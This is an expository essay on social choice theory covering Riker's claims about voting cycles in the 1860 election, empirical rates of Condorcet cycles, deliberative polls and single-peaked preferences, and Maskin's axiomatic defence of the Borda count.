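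Mackie objects that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record, and that the corrected reading leaves no cycle. The sequence of votes also suggests that there was none. The House adopted the amendment, choosing the amended bill over the original, and then passed the amended bill, choosing it over no bill. If members voted sincerely, the amended bill beat both alternatives, so there was no cycle, whichever of the other two a majority preferred. Riker could still be right if enough members voted insincerely, but his claim would then rest on a guess about their motives.

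Mackie attributes the bill's initial failure to "mischiefs and blunders". In the Senate, someone tried to protect the amendment by delaying the vote until the end of the day, but the plan backfired when time ran out. This supports Riker in part, since it shows that control over timing can decide the fate of a bill. But running out the clock works just as well against a proposal that beats every rival, so it is not evidence of a cycle. The episode also does not fit easily into a story of Whig strategy, because Democrats proposed the amendment.

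### The rankings behind the 1860 election

The presidential election of 1860 had four main candidates. Lincoln ran for the Republicans, who opposed the spread of slavery. The Democrats had split. Stephen Douglas wanted the people of each territory to vote on whether to allow slavery, while John Breckinridge ran on a pro-slavery platform. John Bell's Constitutional Union party, led mostly by former Whigs, avoided the subject.

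| Candidate | Popular vote | Electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 39.8% | 180 |
| Douglas | 29.4% | 12 |
| Breckinridge | 18.2% | 72 |
| Bell | 12.6% | 39 |

These results give only first choices. As Tabarrok and Spector (1999) explain in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, the parties printed their own ballots and there were few opinion polls of any kind. Riker had to extrapolate the rest of each ranking from the vote totals and the candidates' positions. He assigned these rankings, as percentages of all voters:

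| First choice | Full rankings (L Lincoln, D Douglas, R Breckinridge, B Bell) |
|---|---|
| Lincoln | LBDR 30.2; LDBR 9.6 |
| Douglas | DRBL 10.4; DBLR 6.8; DLBR 6.8; DRLB 3.7; DLRB 1.8 |
| Breckinridge | RBDL 8.9; RDBL 7.1; RDLB 2.2 |
| Bell | BLDR 5.8; BRDL 3.1; BDLR 2.4; BRLD 0.7; BDRL 0.6 |

Adding up the rankings for each pair of candidates produces a cycle. Lincoln beats Bell 54% to 46%, Bell beats Douglas 52% to 48%, and Douglas beats Lincoln 54% to 46%. Breckinridge loses to all three. Tabarrok and Spector describe the three contests in the cycle as dead heats, but the percentages they list imply these wider gaps.

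The same rankings also produce three winners under different rules. Lincoln wins if the candidate with the most first places is elected. Bell wins if each voter names two acceptable candidates. Douglas wins an instant runoff, in which officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places and transfer those ballots to the next choice. WhyDoMath's *Procedures & Applications* works through this count, in which Bell is eliminated first, then Breckinridge, and Douglas defeats Lincoln in the last round. If Riker's estimates are right, the election illustrates his theory almost perfectly.

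Riker's most important estimate is that about 76% of Lincoln's supporters ranked Bell above Douglas, and the cycle disappears without it. *1860 and Electoral Systems* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2008) reports that Mackie found the estimate implausible because Bell was the candidate of the moderate South and won only about 2% of the vote in the states Lincoln carried. In Mackie's reconstruction, majorities prefer Douglas to Lincoln, Lincoln to Bell, and Bell to Breckinridge.

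Bell's poor showing in the North shows that few northerners ranked him first, but many could still have ranked him second. Lincoln and many other Republicans had once been Whigs, like Bell, and had spent years fighting Douglas's party, so Riker had some reason to guess that most of Lincoln's voters preferred Bell to Douglas. But if the other groups keep the rankings Riker gave them, Bell needs about 72% of Lincoln's voters to prefer him in order to beat Douglas. Switching the preference of fewer than one in twenty of Lincoln's voters from Bell to Douglas in Riker's rankings would be enough for Douglas to beat all three rivals.

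Tabarrok and Spector offer an independent check. They surveyed 100 historians of the period on what share of each candidate's voters held each plausible ranking, and 13 answered in full. On average, the historians thought 47% of Lincoln's voters preferred Bell to Douglas. The contests then come out as follows.

| Contest | Riker's rankings | Historians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln and Bell | Lincoln, 54–46 | Bell, 52–48 |
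| Bell and Douglas | Bell, 52–48 | Douglas, 58–42 |
| Douglas and Lincoln | Douglas, 54–46 | Douglas, 58–42 |

The historians' average is still based on educated guesses, and it differs from Mackie's ranking on whether Lincoln or Bell came second. But the cycle probably never existed, because Douglas beats both by comfortable margins that moderate errors in the estimates would not erase.

### What remains of Riker's case about 1860

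Mackie's correction removes the cycle, but Lincoln still became president even though Riker's rankings, the historians' average and Mackie's own reconstruction all show a majority preferring Douglas to him. In *Antebellum politics concluded*, Mackie reports that five rules choose Douglas: pairwise comparison, the Borda count, approval voting with two votes per person, a runoff between the top two, and a rule that elects whoever has the fewest votes against. He blames the discrepancy on plurality voting, which did not count many voters' preference for Douglas over Lincoln, and on the Electoral College, which he regards as antimajoritarian by design. He argues that democrats have no obligation to defend either.

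This is a good reply to the claim that all rules are equally arbitrary. When five different methods agree and one disagrees, we have reason to suspect the one. But the agreement depends on the corrected rankings, since on Riker's numbers Bell wins under approval voting with two votes. Anyone who makes this reply must also concede that a long-established democratic institution produced a result that most voters would have rejected in a direct choice between the two leading candidates. Riker was right that the voting rule affected the outcome, even though his explanation in terms of cycles fails.

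Riker also claimed that Lincoln used manipulation to split the Democrats, through a manoeuvre in the 1858 Illinois Senate race that made Douglas look hostile to slavery. But the division of the votes cast against Lincoln in 1860 did not decide the election. Marquette Law School's *Could Lincoln Have Been Defeated in 1860?* calculates that a single opponent who received all of those votes would have had 60.3% of the popular vote and still lost the Electoral College by 169 to 134. Lincoln's votes were concentrated in the populous free states, where he mostly won outright majorities. A united Democratic Party might still have changed some votes by campaigning better.

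An attempt at agenda manipulation failed in 1860. According to Breckinridge's biographer William Davis, whom Tabarrok and Spector cite, Jefferson Davis persuaded Breckinridge to accept the nomination so that he could offer to withdraw, in the hope that Douglas and Bell would also withdraw in favour of one compromise candidate. Douglas refused, and Breckinridge felt honour-bound to stay in. Manipulating an agenda requires other people's cooperation, a requirement that the general theorems about manipulability leave out.

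### Why legislatures are a poor place to look

Even a complete refutation of Riker's examples would not show that cycles are rare. In *Public Choice Defended*, a review of Mackie's book, the law professor Saul Levmore offers the analogy of a doctor whose theory is that obesity causes heart attacks. If the doctor's own patients turn out to have had something else, the theory loses those examples but may still be true. Levmore also thinks Congress is a terrible place to look for cycles. Its procedures put questions to a yes-or-no vote one at a time, and two options cannot form a cycle. Party discipline keeps many alternatives from reaching a vote, and members can often divide a complicated proposal and vote on the parts.

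Levmore expects to find more cycles in families, in classes choosing an exam format, and in presidential primaries with many candidates. He says any parent or teacher will recognise these examples, but he gives no counts. He is right, though, that roll calls are the wrong evidence. Testing his expectation requires voters' rankings of all the options, whether or not the official rule uses them.

### How often cycles occur

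A standard of comparison comes from voters who choose their rankings at random. With three options and no ties there are six possible rankings, so three voters can produce 6³ = 216 profiles. A cycle arises only if the three hold ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the reverse rankings CBA, ACB and BAC. Three people can share out each set in six ways, which makes 12 profiles with a cycle, or 5.6% of the total. For nine voters the rate is 7.8%, and as the number of voters grows it approaches

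1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

More options raise the risk. With ten options, a large random electorate lacks an option that beats all the others almost half the time.

Random voters are a bad model of real ones, however. They split almost evenly on every pair of options, so chance decides the majorities no matter how many people vote. When opinion leans even slightly one way on each pair, a large electorate reliably produces a majority for the favored option, and a cycle appears only if the leanings themselves form one. Mackie, in *Is Democracy Impossible?*, points out that real rankings are at least mildly correlated with one another, and argues that reasonable voting rules therefore tend to choose the same outcome.

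Election surveys and ballots contain few voting cycles. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, in *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), examined national election surveys from the United States, France and Germany and found almost no sign of cycles. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann (2012) extracted 883 three-candidate contests, each with between 350 and 1,957 voters, from the ballots of 84 elections in the records of the Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation. Only 0.7% contained a cycle. In American election surveys from 1970 to 2004, the rate was 0.4%. Both rates are less than a tenth of the rate expected if voters ranked candidates at random. However, the 883 contests are not independent tests, because those extracted from the same election share voters and candidates.

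Adrian Van Deemen's *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox* (2014) reports a much higher rate. It reviewed earlier studies covering 265 elections and found 25 cycles, or 9.4%. This is close to the rate for random voters, but probably by coincidence. Researchers are more likely to write about an election because it has a cycle, so cycles will be overrepresented in published cases.

Andrew Myers, a computer scientist who runs a website for ranked-choice polls, reported in 2024 on 10,354 of them, the largest set of ballots and one not selected for its interest to researchers. Among polls with at least ten voters, 17% had no option that beat every other, sometimes because of ties. The figure fell to 2.1% among polls with at least 100 voters and 1.2% among those with at least 300. These polls are not political and often have long lists of options, which makes the low figures for large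 groups more impressive. The high figure for small groups supports Levmore's suspicion about families and classrooms, and gives committees more reason than cities to worry about cycles.

### What ballots leave out

All these rates describe the options put to voters. Levmore gives an example in which somebody adds new ones. Three equal groups are deciding whether Greece, Egypt or Turkey should receive $1 billion in aid. One group ranks them Greece, Egypt, Turkey; another Egypt, Turkey, Greece; and the last Turkey, Egypt, Greece. Egypt beats both rivals, so the ballots would show no cycle. An opponent of aid to Egypt can then propose giving Egypt the money on condition that it spends it in the United States. If that doesn't split the majority, the opponent can try $1.2 billion, or a condition about fighting terrorism. Levmore thinks that somebody with enough freedom to invent proposals can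 eventually divide almost any majority.

Mackie replies that a cycle among such similar proposals is harmless, since the same country gets roughly the same money whichever one wins. Levmore answers that $200 million matters a lot to people whose favourite programme goes without it. Whether a cycle does harm depends on how different its options are, which a count of cycles does not measure. The fact that someone could invent a cycle is also weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because legislatures restrict amendments and members may notice what the proposer is doing.

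The election of 1860 shows that options and people can be excluded before anyone votes. William Seward led Lincoln by 173 votes to 102 on the first ballot of the Republican convention but lost the nomination on the third, so the general election provides no evidence of how he would have done against Douglas. No candidate had a slate of electors in every state, so even some first choices may reflect which candidates were available at the polling place. The people held in slavery, who had the most at stake, could not vote at all. Cycles can therefore be rare among recorded ballots even when the record is heavily distorted by the options and people it leaves out.

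### Whether rarity answers the theorem

Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that critics such as Mackie and Regenwetter miss the point even if they are right about the facts. He separates the theorem, a statement about mathematical functions, from its applications. The frequency of cycles matters if the worry is that voting will be unstable. But one can also use the theorem to test definitions of "the will of the people", and he thinks frequency is irrelevant to that use.

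Ingham argues against the populist principle that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other feasible result. Supporters of this principle mean it to cover possible elections as well as actual ones, so Ingham imagines an election with three decent candidates, honest campaigns, well-informed citizens who vote sincerely, and an accurate count. The voters' preferences form a majority cycle. If what the people prefer is what a majority prefers, then the people consider every possible winner worse than some other candidate, and no result could be legitimate under the principle. Since nobody in the example has done anything wrong, Ingham takes this as a reason to reject the principle. The argument also applies if votes are treated as judgments about the common good, because majority judgments can form cycles too.

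A single conceivable case is enough for this argument, just as an imaginary runaway trolley can count against a moral theory, so the complaint on Bet On It that Riker confuses what is possible with what is real does not refute it. Ingham also denies that the case is too outlandish to trust. It requires some voters to rank a moderate below both a left-wing and a right-wing candidate, and he cites Regenwetter and colleagues, who found people whose rankings do not fit along a single line in every real electorate they studied.

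A populist could define the people's preference differently. Ingham argues that any adequate definition should satisfy weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem it must sometimes violate transitivity. He admits that this is not enough for his purpose, because an intransitive ranking can still have a top option that nothing beats. He therefore turns to later theorems. If a definition treats citizens alike and options alike, never counts extra support against an option, and depends only on citizens' strict preferences, it amounts to a quota rule, under which the people prefer x to y when at least q of the n citizens do. Every quota short of unanimity produces a cycle at some profile once the number of options reaches 1/(1 − q/n).

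With nine voters and a quota of six, the formula shows that a cycle needs at least three options. In the nine-voter election, this quota removes the cycle because only five voters prefer C to A, so nothing beats A. But if three voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A, and three rank C, A, B, each majority has exactly six votes and the cycle returns. Raising the quota to seven makes cycles harder to produce, but they are still possible with five or more options.

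The Borda count escapes these theorems because it always puts some option at the top, and Ingham can exclude it only by insisting on IIA. He argues that a statement about whether the people prefer x to y should express their attitudes to x and y alone. This is a better defence of IIA than Arrow's story about the dead candidate because it concerns what the statement means rather than how officials should count votes. It will not persuade anyone who wants to use rankings to infer how strongly people prefer one option to another.

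The populist could more simply make the principle conditional. If the people prefer one option to every other, choosing a different one is illegitimate. Otherwise, a fair procedure may decide. Ingham argues that if the people sometimes lack a will, no result could then express it, so none would be legitimate. That follows from his version of the principle but not from the conditional one. The amendment is not arbitrary, because it is reasonable to excuse a government from a duty that no result could fulfil. But it weakens the populist's position, which now allows that a result can be legitimate without expressing a popular will, and Ingham can ask why procedure should not explain legitimacy everywhere.

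Ingham refutes the claim that legitimacy always requires a popular will, but not the weaker populist view that decisions must follow the popular will when there is one. How much of politics this view covers depends on how often one option beats all the others, so the rarity of cycles still matters. In the polls with at least 300 voters that Myers studied, one option beat all the others almost 99% of the time.

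## Deliberative polls and opinions that lie along one line

Cycles are rare in large electorates, possibly because voters tend to see the options as points on a common line, for example from left to right. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority rule cannot cycle if every voter has a favourite on the same line and likes other options less the further they lie from that favourite in either direction. When voters' rankings fit this pattern, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people's rankings move closer to this pattern when they discuss an issue.

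### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

Suppose a town has to choose a speed limit of 20, 30 or 40 miles an hour. Someone who wants 20 will normally rank 30 above 40, and someone who wants 40 will normally rank 30 above 20. Someone who wants 30 may rank either of the others second. These four rankings are single-peaked on the line 20–30–40. The other two rankings put 30 last, so a graph of how much the voter likes each limit would fall and then rise. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a ranking is single-peaked exactly when its graph has no such valley.

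Voter i's ranking is single-peaked on a line if, whenever y lies between x and z, i strictly prefers y to at least one of x and z. A profile is single-peaked if every voter's ranking is single-peaked on the same line. Any one person's ranking is single-peaked on some line, such as the one that lists the options in that person's order of preference, so the condition restricts rankings only when voters must share a line.

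To see why majority rule then works, suppose the number of voters is odd and nobody's ranking has ties. Let m be the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered along the line by their favourites. Voters whose favourite is m prefer it to any option x on its left. So do voters whose favourite lies to the right of m, because m is between x and their favourite. These two groups include the median voter and everyone to the right, so they form a majority. The same argument works for options to the right of m, so m beats every other option.

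The rest of the social ranking is transitive too. Suppose majorities preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. If we delete all the other options from the ballots, the shortened rankings still fit the line, so one of the three options must beat the other two. But in a cycle each option loses to another, so there can be no cycle. The number of voters has to be odd because ties can make the social ranking intransitive. If there are only two voters, and one ranks x, y, z while the other ranks y, z, x, then x ties with both y and z, although y beats z.

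Single-peakedness also removes the problem that Riker took from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose each voter names a favourite and the median wins. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the median can change the result only by naming a point to the right of it, which moves the result further from their favourite. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that median rules of this kind are strategy-proof. This holds only within the single-peaked domain, and List and colleagues note that Penn, Patty and Gailmard later found opportunities for manipulation outside it.

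The nine voters' rankings in the running election don't fit any single line. On a line, one of the three options would be in the middle, and no single-peaked ranking puts the middle option last. But four voters rank C last, three rank A last and two rank B last. If the two who rank C, A, B switched to C, B, A, everyone would fit the line A–B–C, and the median voter would be one of the three who rank B first. B would beat A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, and C would still beat A by 5 to 4, so the social ranking would be B, C, A.

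### Why discussion might produce a common line

Arrow thought that a voting rule could not create the agreement that social choice needs. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argue that discussion can help to create it. They take the impossibility theorems to show that democracy needs discussion as well as voting, not that democratic decisions are impossible. Social choice theory also shows that supporters of deliberation can aim for much less than unanimity, since people whose opinions lie along one line may still want opposite ends of it.

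List calls agreement on the line "meta-agreement", and getting from it to single-peaked rankings takes three steps. List and colleagues use the example of a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power.

1. Participants come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment.
2. They learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas cleaner but more expensive, and wind cleaner and more expensive still, so they all place the options in the same order.
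3. Each participant picks a favourite and ranks the other options by how far they lie from it on either side.

The third step can fail. Parents may agree that the options for a school budget run from low to high and still rank the middle one last, because they want either an excellent state school or low taxes that leave them money for a private one. The first step can also be difficult when the dimension is a contested value such as freedom or sustainability, because people may find it as hard to agree on what the value means as on which policy to adopt.

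Aldred (2004), in a comment also titled *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, agreed that much of the conflict between the two theories was illusory. But Aldred suggested that participants might simply copy their rankings from politicians they identify with, so their preferences could become single-peaked without much thought.

### Rankings before and after nine polls

A deliberative poll measures what a random sample of the public thinks before and after serious discussion. Organisers interview the sample, send balanced briefing materials to those who agree to take part, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators, and they question panels of competing experts. At the end they answer the original questions again.

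List and colleagues used nine such polls, in which participants ranked three to five options on thirteen issues. Six polls were about electricity in Texas. The others covered the British monarchy, Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and two issues in New Haven, Connecticut: the future of the airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue.

Perfect single-peakedness is too much to expect of a large group. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) describes the single-peaked elections in its collection as degenerate cases. List and colleagues therefore measured how close each group came, with the formula

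S = m/n,

where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number whose rankings fit any one line. In the running election S is 7/9, because the line A–B–C fits everyone except the two voters who rank B last.

With k options and no ties, 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the k! possible rankings fit any given line, so S, the share of the group that the best line fits, is at least 2ᵏ⁻¹/k!. This minimum is 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five. The running election has a cycle even though its S is 78%, so a high S does not guarantee that one option beats the rest. It does make this more likely, as List and colleagues confirmed by generating a million random profiles.

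S rose by an average of 10 percentage points across the thirteen issues. The size of the change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received and how much participants knew at the end.

| Prior attention | Issues | Average S before | Average S after | Change, better-informed half | Change, less-informed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Texas electricity policies, New Haven revenue sharing | 7 | 49% | 63% | +21 points | +13 points |
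| Moderate: goals of Texas electricity policy | 3 | 31% | 42% | +13 points | +10 points |
| High: British monarchy, Australian republic, New Haven airport | 3 | 75% | 74% | +8 points | −11 points |

The last two columns leave out three Texas polls that asked too few factual questions. The high starting score for the prominent issues is less impressive than it looks, because all three issues had only three options, which makes the lowest possible score 67%. But List and colleagues also measured changes relative to each issue's minimum and found the same pattern.

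Revenue sharing changed most, from 52% to 80%. Its four options have an obvious order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing. But people still wanted different things. State incentives led with 48 first choices before the discussion, and voluntary agreements led with 51 afterwards. Agreement on the favourite rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. This is good evidence for Dryzek and List's claim that people can come to see the options along the same line without agreeing on a favourite.

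The evidence about cycles is weaker. On all thirteen issues, some option beat or tied with all the others both before and after the discussion, so the polls contain no case in which discussion created a majority winner where there had been none. Discussion changed which option won on eight of the thirteen issues. In Australia, the majority winner changed from a president elected by the people to one appointed by parliament, but it stayed the same among people from the original sample who did not attend.

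The results favour learning over the copying that Aldred worried about, but they do not settle the matter. In all ten comparisons, S rose more among participants who finished with better factual knowledge. But people who absorb facts easily may also be better at noticing which rankings politicians hold.

Riker wrote that discussion could give voters a common view of the political dimension and so guarantee a transitive result, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without being prominent, as electricity supply often is. That is a fair answer, but nine of their thirteen issues concern electricity in one state, and two of the three prominent ones are constitutional questions on which Riker would have expected discussion to fail.

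### Testing whether the discussion was responsible

Participants in a deliberative poll also read briefing materials and talk to friends before the weekend, so the organised discussion might explain little of any change between the two interviews. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, separated the effect of the discussion from these earlier influences with an experiment inside the New Haven poll. They randomly assigned eight small groups to discuss the airport first and eight to discuss revenue sharing first, and questioned everyone again between the two sessions.

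On revenue sharing, S rose by 21 points among those who had just discussed it and by 7 points among those who had discussed the airport. After the groups switched topics, it rose by 21 points among those who then discussed revenue sharing and fell by 2 among the others. The organised discussion therefore seems to have caused most of the change on revenue sharing, but it had little if any effect on the airport. Farrar and colleagues think this is because people had already thought about the airport, which the main local newspaper had covered in 74 articles over the previous year, compared with seven on revenue sharing. This explanation is plausible, but the two issues also differ in many other ways. The experiment used the same 132 people as two of the thirteen results above, so it clarifies those results but is not an independent case.

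Later work has used simulations, with mixed results. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that when simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, replicated some of their results and then built a model in which voters also discuss where the candidates stand. In simulations calibrated with data from America in One Room, an American deliberative poll, discussion reduced cycles and brought preferences closer to single-peakedness. Sahrani also proved that participants can gain by being dishonest during the discussion in a variety of circumstances, so Riker's problem of manipulation can arise before anyone votes.

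### When one line is not enough

Many political choices involve several dimensions. Suppose three legislators are deciding on taxes and defence spending together. Each possible policy is a point on a map, with taxes increasing from west to east and defence spending from south to north. The legislators' favourite policies form a triangle with equal sides. Of any two policies, each legislator prefers the one closer to their favourite.

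Every policy on this map loses to some other policy. No point lies on all three of the lines that join two legislators' favourites, so for any policy there is a pair of legislators whose line does not pass through it. Moving the policy straight towards that line brings it closer to both of their favourites, so those two legislators vote for the change.

An agenda-setter can exploit this. A proposal can even cross the line and stop just short of the current policy's mirror image, and it will still be slightly closer to both favourites. Suppose the current policy is at the centre of the triangle and the agenda-setter makes three such proposals, one across each side in turn. Each passes by 2 votes to 1. The policy ends up about one and a half side-lengths from where it began, and at least about twice as far from every legislator's favourite as at the start. More rounds can take it as far away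 as the agenda-setter likes.

The McKelvey–Schofield theorem generalises this. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if no policy is stable against every alternative, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to a wider class of preferences. With two or more dimensions, a stable policy usually exists only when the voters' favourites happen to balance around a centre, for example with one voter in the middle and the rest in opposite pairs. Black's result therefore requires more than each voter having a favourite and disliking moves away from it.

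The theorem shows that such chains exist, but not that legislatures follow them. A legislature would follow one only if somebody were free to propose any policy and the legislators kept voting for small gains without looking ahead. Legislators can also vote on taxes and defence separately, so that each vote has a median, although the outcome then depends on how the rules divide policy into issues.

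Discussion can also achieve less when an issue has several dimensions. In two of the Texas polls, participants ranked five goals, including low cost, environmental quality and a reliable supply. Even after the weekend of discussion, the best line fitted the rankings of only 36% of participants in one poll and 33% in the other.

### Ballots that do not fit

Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, accept that results like Black's explain when majority cycles do not arise. But they deny that restricting the domain solves Arrow's problem for voting in practice, because a constitution cannot reasonably provide that "all votes are rejected and no election result delivered" if the ballots fail some mathematical condition.

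Arrow's theorem still applies if the constitution uses majority rule whenever that gives a transitive ranking and another rule when it doesn't, because the combined rule covers every profile. Suppose the fallback is plurality. The running election has a cycle, so plurality decides and ranks A above C. If the two voters who rank C, A, B switch to C, B, A, the cycle disappears and majority rule ranks C above A. Nobody has changed their mind about A and C, so the combined rule violates IIA.

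Restricting the domain is more useful to people who know in advance what kind of decision they will face. A committee that votes only on how much to spend on one programme can usually rely on Black's result. The designers of a national constitution cannot, because they have to provide for candidates and disputes that nobody has thought of yet.

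## The Borda count: letting the position of other options count

Designers who cannot restrict the domain but still want a transitive ranking can relax independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The open problem Arrow most wanted solved was how to weaken this condition without dropping it. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin proposes weakening it just enough for a rule to take account of how strongly people prefer one option to another. He proves that only the Borda count satisfies this weaker condition together with a list of standard ones.

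### How the count works

Jean-Charles de Borda published the rule in France in 1781. The score of x is

B(x) = Σᵢ (number of options that voter i ranks below x),

and x ranks at least as high as y whenever B(x) ≥ B(y). Scores are numbers, so the social ranking is always complete and transitive. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The running election comes out as follows.

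| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 | 7 |

A and B tie, and C comes last. An option's score also equals its total votes across its pairwise contests, so A's 10 points are its 6 votes against B plus its 4 against C. The count breaks the majority cycle by ranking A above C, although five of the nine voters prefer C to A, and it turns A's 6–3 win over B into a tie.

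The Borda count violates IIA because moving C in some voters' rankings can break the tie between A and B. If the three voters who rank B, C, A move C to the bottom, A rises to 13 points while B stays at 10. A now wins alone, although no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

### What IIA prevents and what it forbids

Maskin does not think IIA is pointless. He gives a stylised version of the 2016 Republican presidential primaries, many of which used plurality voting.

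| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Donald Trump wins under plurality with 40%, although 60% of the voters prefer John Kasich to him. Marco Rubio is a spoiler, because he and Kasich split the votes of the people who do not want Trump. If the middle group moves Rubio from first place to last, its ranking becomes Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and Kasich wins with 60%. No voter has changed their order of Kasich and Trump, so under IIA the social order of the two must stay the same. Almost any sensible rule puts Kasich ahead after the change, so a rule that satisfies IIA must also put him ahead before it.

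A runoff between the top two candidates does not solve the problem. If the second and third groups swap sizes, Trump and Rubio reach the runoff with 40% and 35% of the vote, and Trump wins. If Rubio's supporters rank him last instead, Kasich wins outright in the first round.

Maskin objects that IIA also forbids a rule to respond to a third option's position when there is no vote splitting. Both profiles below have 100 voters and three options. In each, 55 voters rank y, x, z, and the other 45 rank x above y. The profiles differ only in where those 45 voters place z.

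| Ranking of the 45 | Ranking of the 55 | x | y | z | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | y, x, z | 145 | 110 | 45 | x |
| x, y, z | y, x, z | 145 | 155 | 0 | y |

(Maskin gives 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, which adds 100 to every total and leaves the rankings as they are.)

Moving z reverses the social order of x and y although every voter's order of the two stays the same. This violates IIA, as the plurality result does, but here z takes no first places from y, because nobody ranks z first in either profile. In *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020), Maskin wrote that IIA is too heavy-handed a way to rule out vote-splitting. He thinks the Borda count has a good reason to treat the two profiles differently, because the 45 people who put another option between x and y probably care more about the difference between those two.

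Many will still find the first result hard to accept, because y has 55 of the 100 first places in that profile and beats each rival by majority vote, yet x wins. The Borda count does give an option like y some protection. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting*, a January 2025 blog post supporting Maskin, credits the mathematician Donald Saari with showing that, among rules that award points by position, only the Borda count always ranks an option that beats every other above an option that loses to every other.

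### What a third option reveals about strength of preference

Maskin makes the inference precise by imagining an observer who sees a voter's ranking but not the utilities behind it, u(x), u(y) and u(z). The observer treats these as random draws from some unknown distribution and assumes only that they are exchangeable, meaning that any three utility levels are equally likely to belong to x, y and z in any order. The expected gap between u(x) and u(y) is therefore larger when the voter ranks z between x and y than when the voter does not.

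To see why, take any three levels r > t > s. If z is in the middle, x and y have the levels r and s, and the gap is r − s. If z is at the bottom, the gap is r − t, and if z is at the top, it is t − s. Both of these gaps are smaller than r − s, and because exchangeability makes the two cases equally likely, their average is (r − s)/2, half the gap when z is in the middle. The Borda count has the same ratio, since ranking x two places above y gives x a lead of 2 points and ranking x one place above y gives x a lead of 1.

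The match holds only for the average of the two one-place gaps. If voters typically adore their favourite and find the other two about equally bad, the step from first to second place is much larger than the step from second to third, but the Borda count gives both the same weight. Maskin's observer can't know which step is larger, though someone who has studied the voters might. With four or more options, exchangeability no longer guarantees even that a two-place gap is on average twice a one-place gap.

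Exchangeability is reasonable when people choose a rule before they know what it will decide, which is how Maskin defends it. It can fail badly once the candidates are known. If z is a near-copy of x, voters who favour x will rank x, z, y whether they loathe y or barely mind it.

Exchangeability supports comparing two rankings that the same person might have held, but the Borda count also weighs different people's preferences against each other. In the running election, six voters rank A one place above B and three rank B two places above A, and under the rule the three exactly cancel the six. Maskin acknowledges that the count implies such comparisons, and points out that they follow from his conditions taken together, although none of the conditions mentions them. Arrow's doubt that different people's utilities have a common unit therefore remains. The Borda count stipulates one place on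 a ballot as the unit, and the argument for it is that there is no better choice if voters are to be treated equally and rankings are the only evidence.

### Modified IIA and the other conditions

Modified IIA applies to any two profiles in which every voter

1. orders x and y the same way in both, and
2. has the same number of other options between x and y in both.

The social order of x and y must then be the same in both profiles. Ordinary IIA requires this whenever the first clause holds, so the second clause is the only relaxation. The Borda count satisfies this weaker condition because a ballot that ranks x above y gives x a lead of one point plus one for each option between them. Plurality violates it because Rubio moves from above both Kasich and Trump to below both without coming between them. The two 45/55 profiles are not a counterexample, because z moves between x and y.

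Anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness come from Kenneth May, who proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all three when there are two options. The other conditions are listed in full below.

- *Unrestricted domain.* This is Arrow's condition, except that Maskin allows ties only in the social ranking and not on the ballots.
- *Anonymity.* If voters exchange ballots, the social ranking stays the same.
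- *Neutrality.* If we rename the options on every ballot, the social ranking changes only by the same renaming.
- *Positive responsiveness.* If x rises relative to y on some ballots, it does not fall relative to y in the social ranking, and if the two were tied, x moves ahead. Maskin requires this only where every voter ranks x or y first, so that even runoffs, which violate the general version, can comply.
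- *Ranking consistency.* If the rule gives several separate groups the same social ranking without ties, the option at the top of it also comes first when the groups vote together.
- *Continuity.* If x ranks at least as high as y in a series of profiles that come closer and closer to some final profile, it does so in the final profile too.

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only social welfare function that meets these six conditions and modified IIA. Weak Pareto and the absence of a dictator follow from these conditions. Each condition is necessary, because without it another rule would also satisfy the rest.

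| Condition dropped | A rule that meets all the rest |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority rule |
| Modified IIA | Runoff voting |
| Anonymity | A Borda count in which some voters' points weigh more |
| Neutrality | A Borda count with bonus points for one option |
| Positive responsiveness | A permanent tie among all options |
| Ranking consistency | A rule found by Gabriel Gendler, described below |
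| Continuity | A rule that departs from the Borda count only at certain exact ties |

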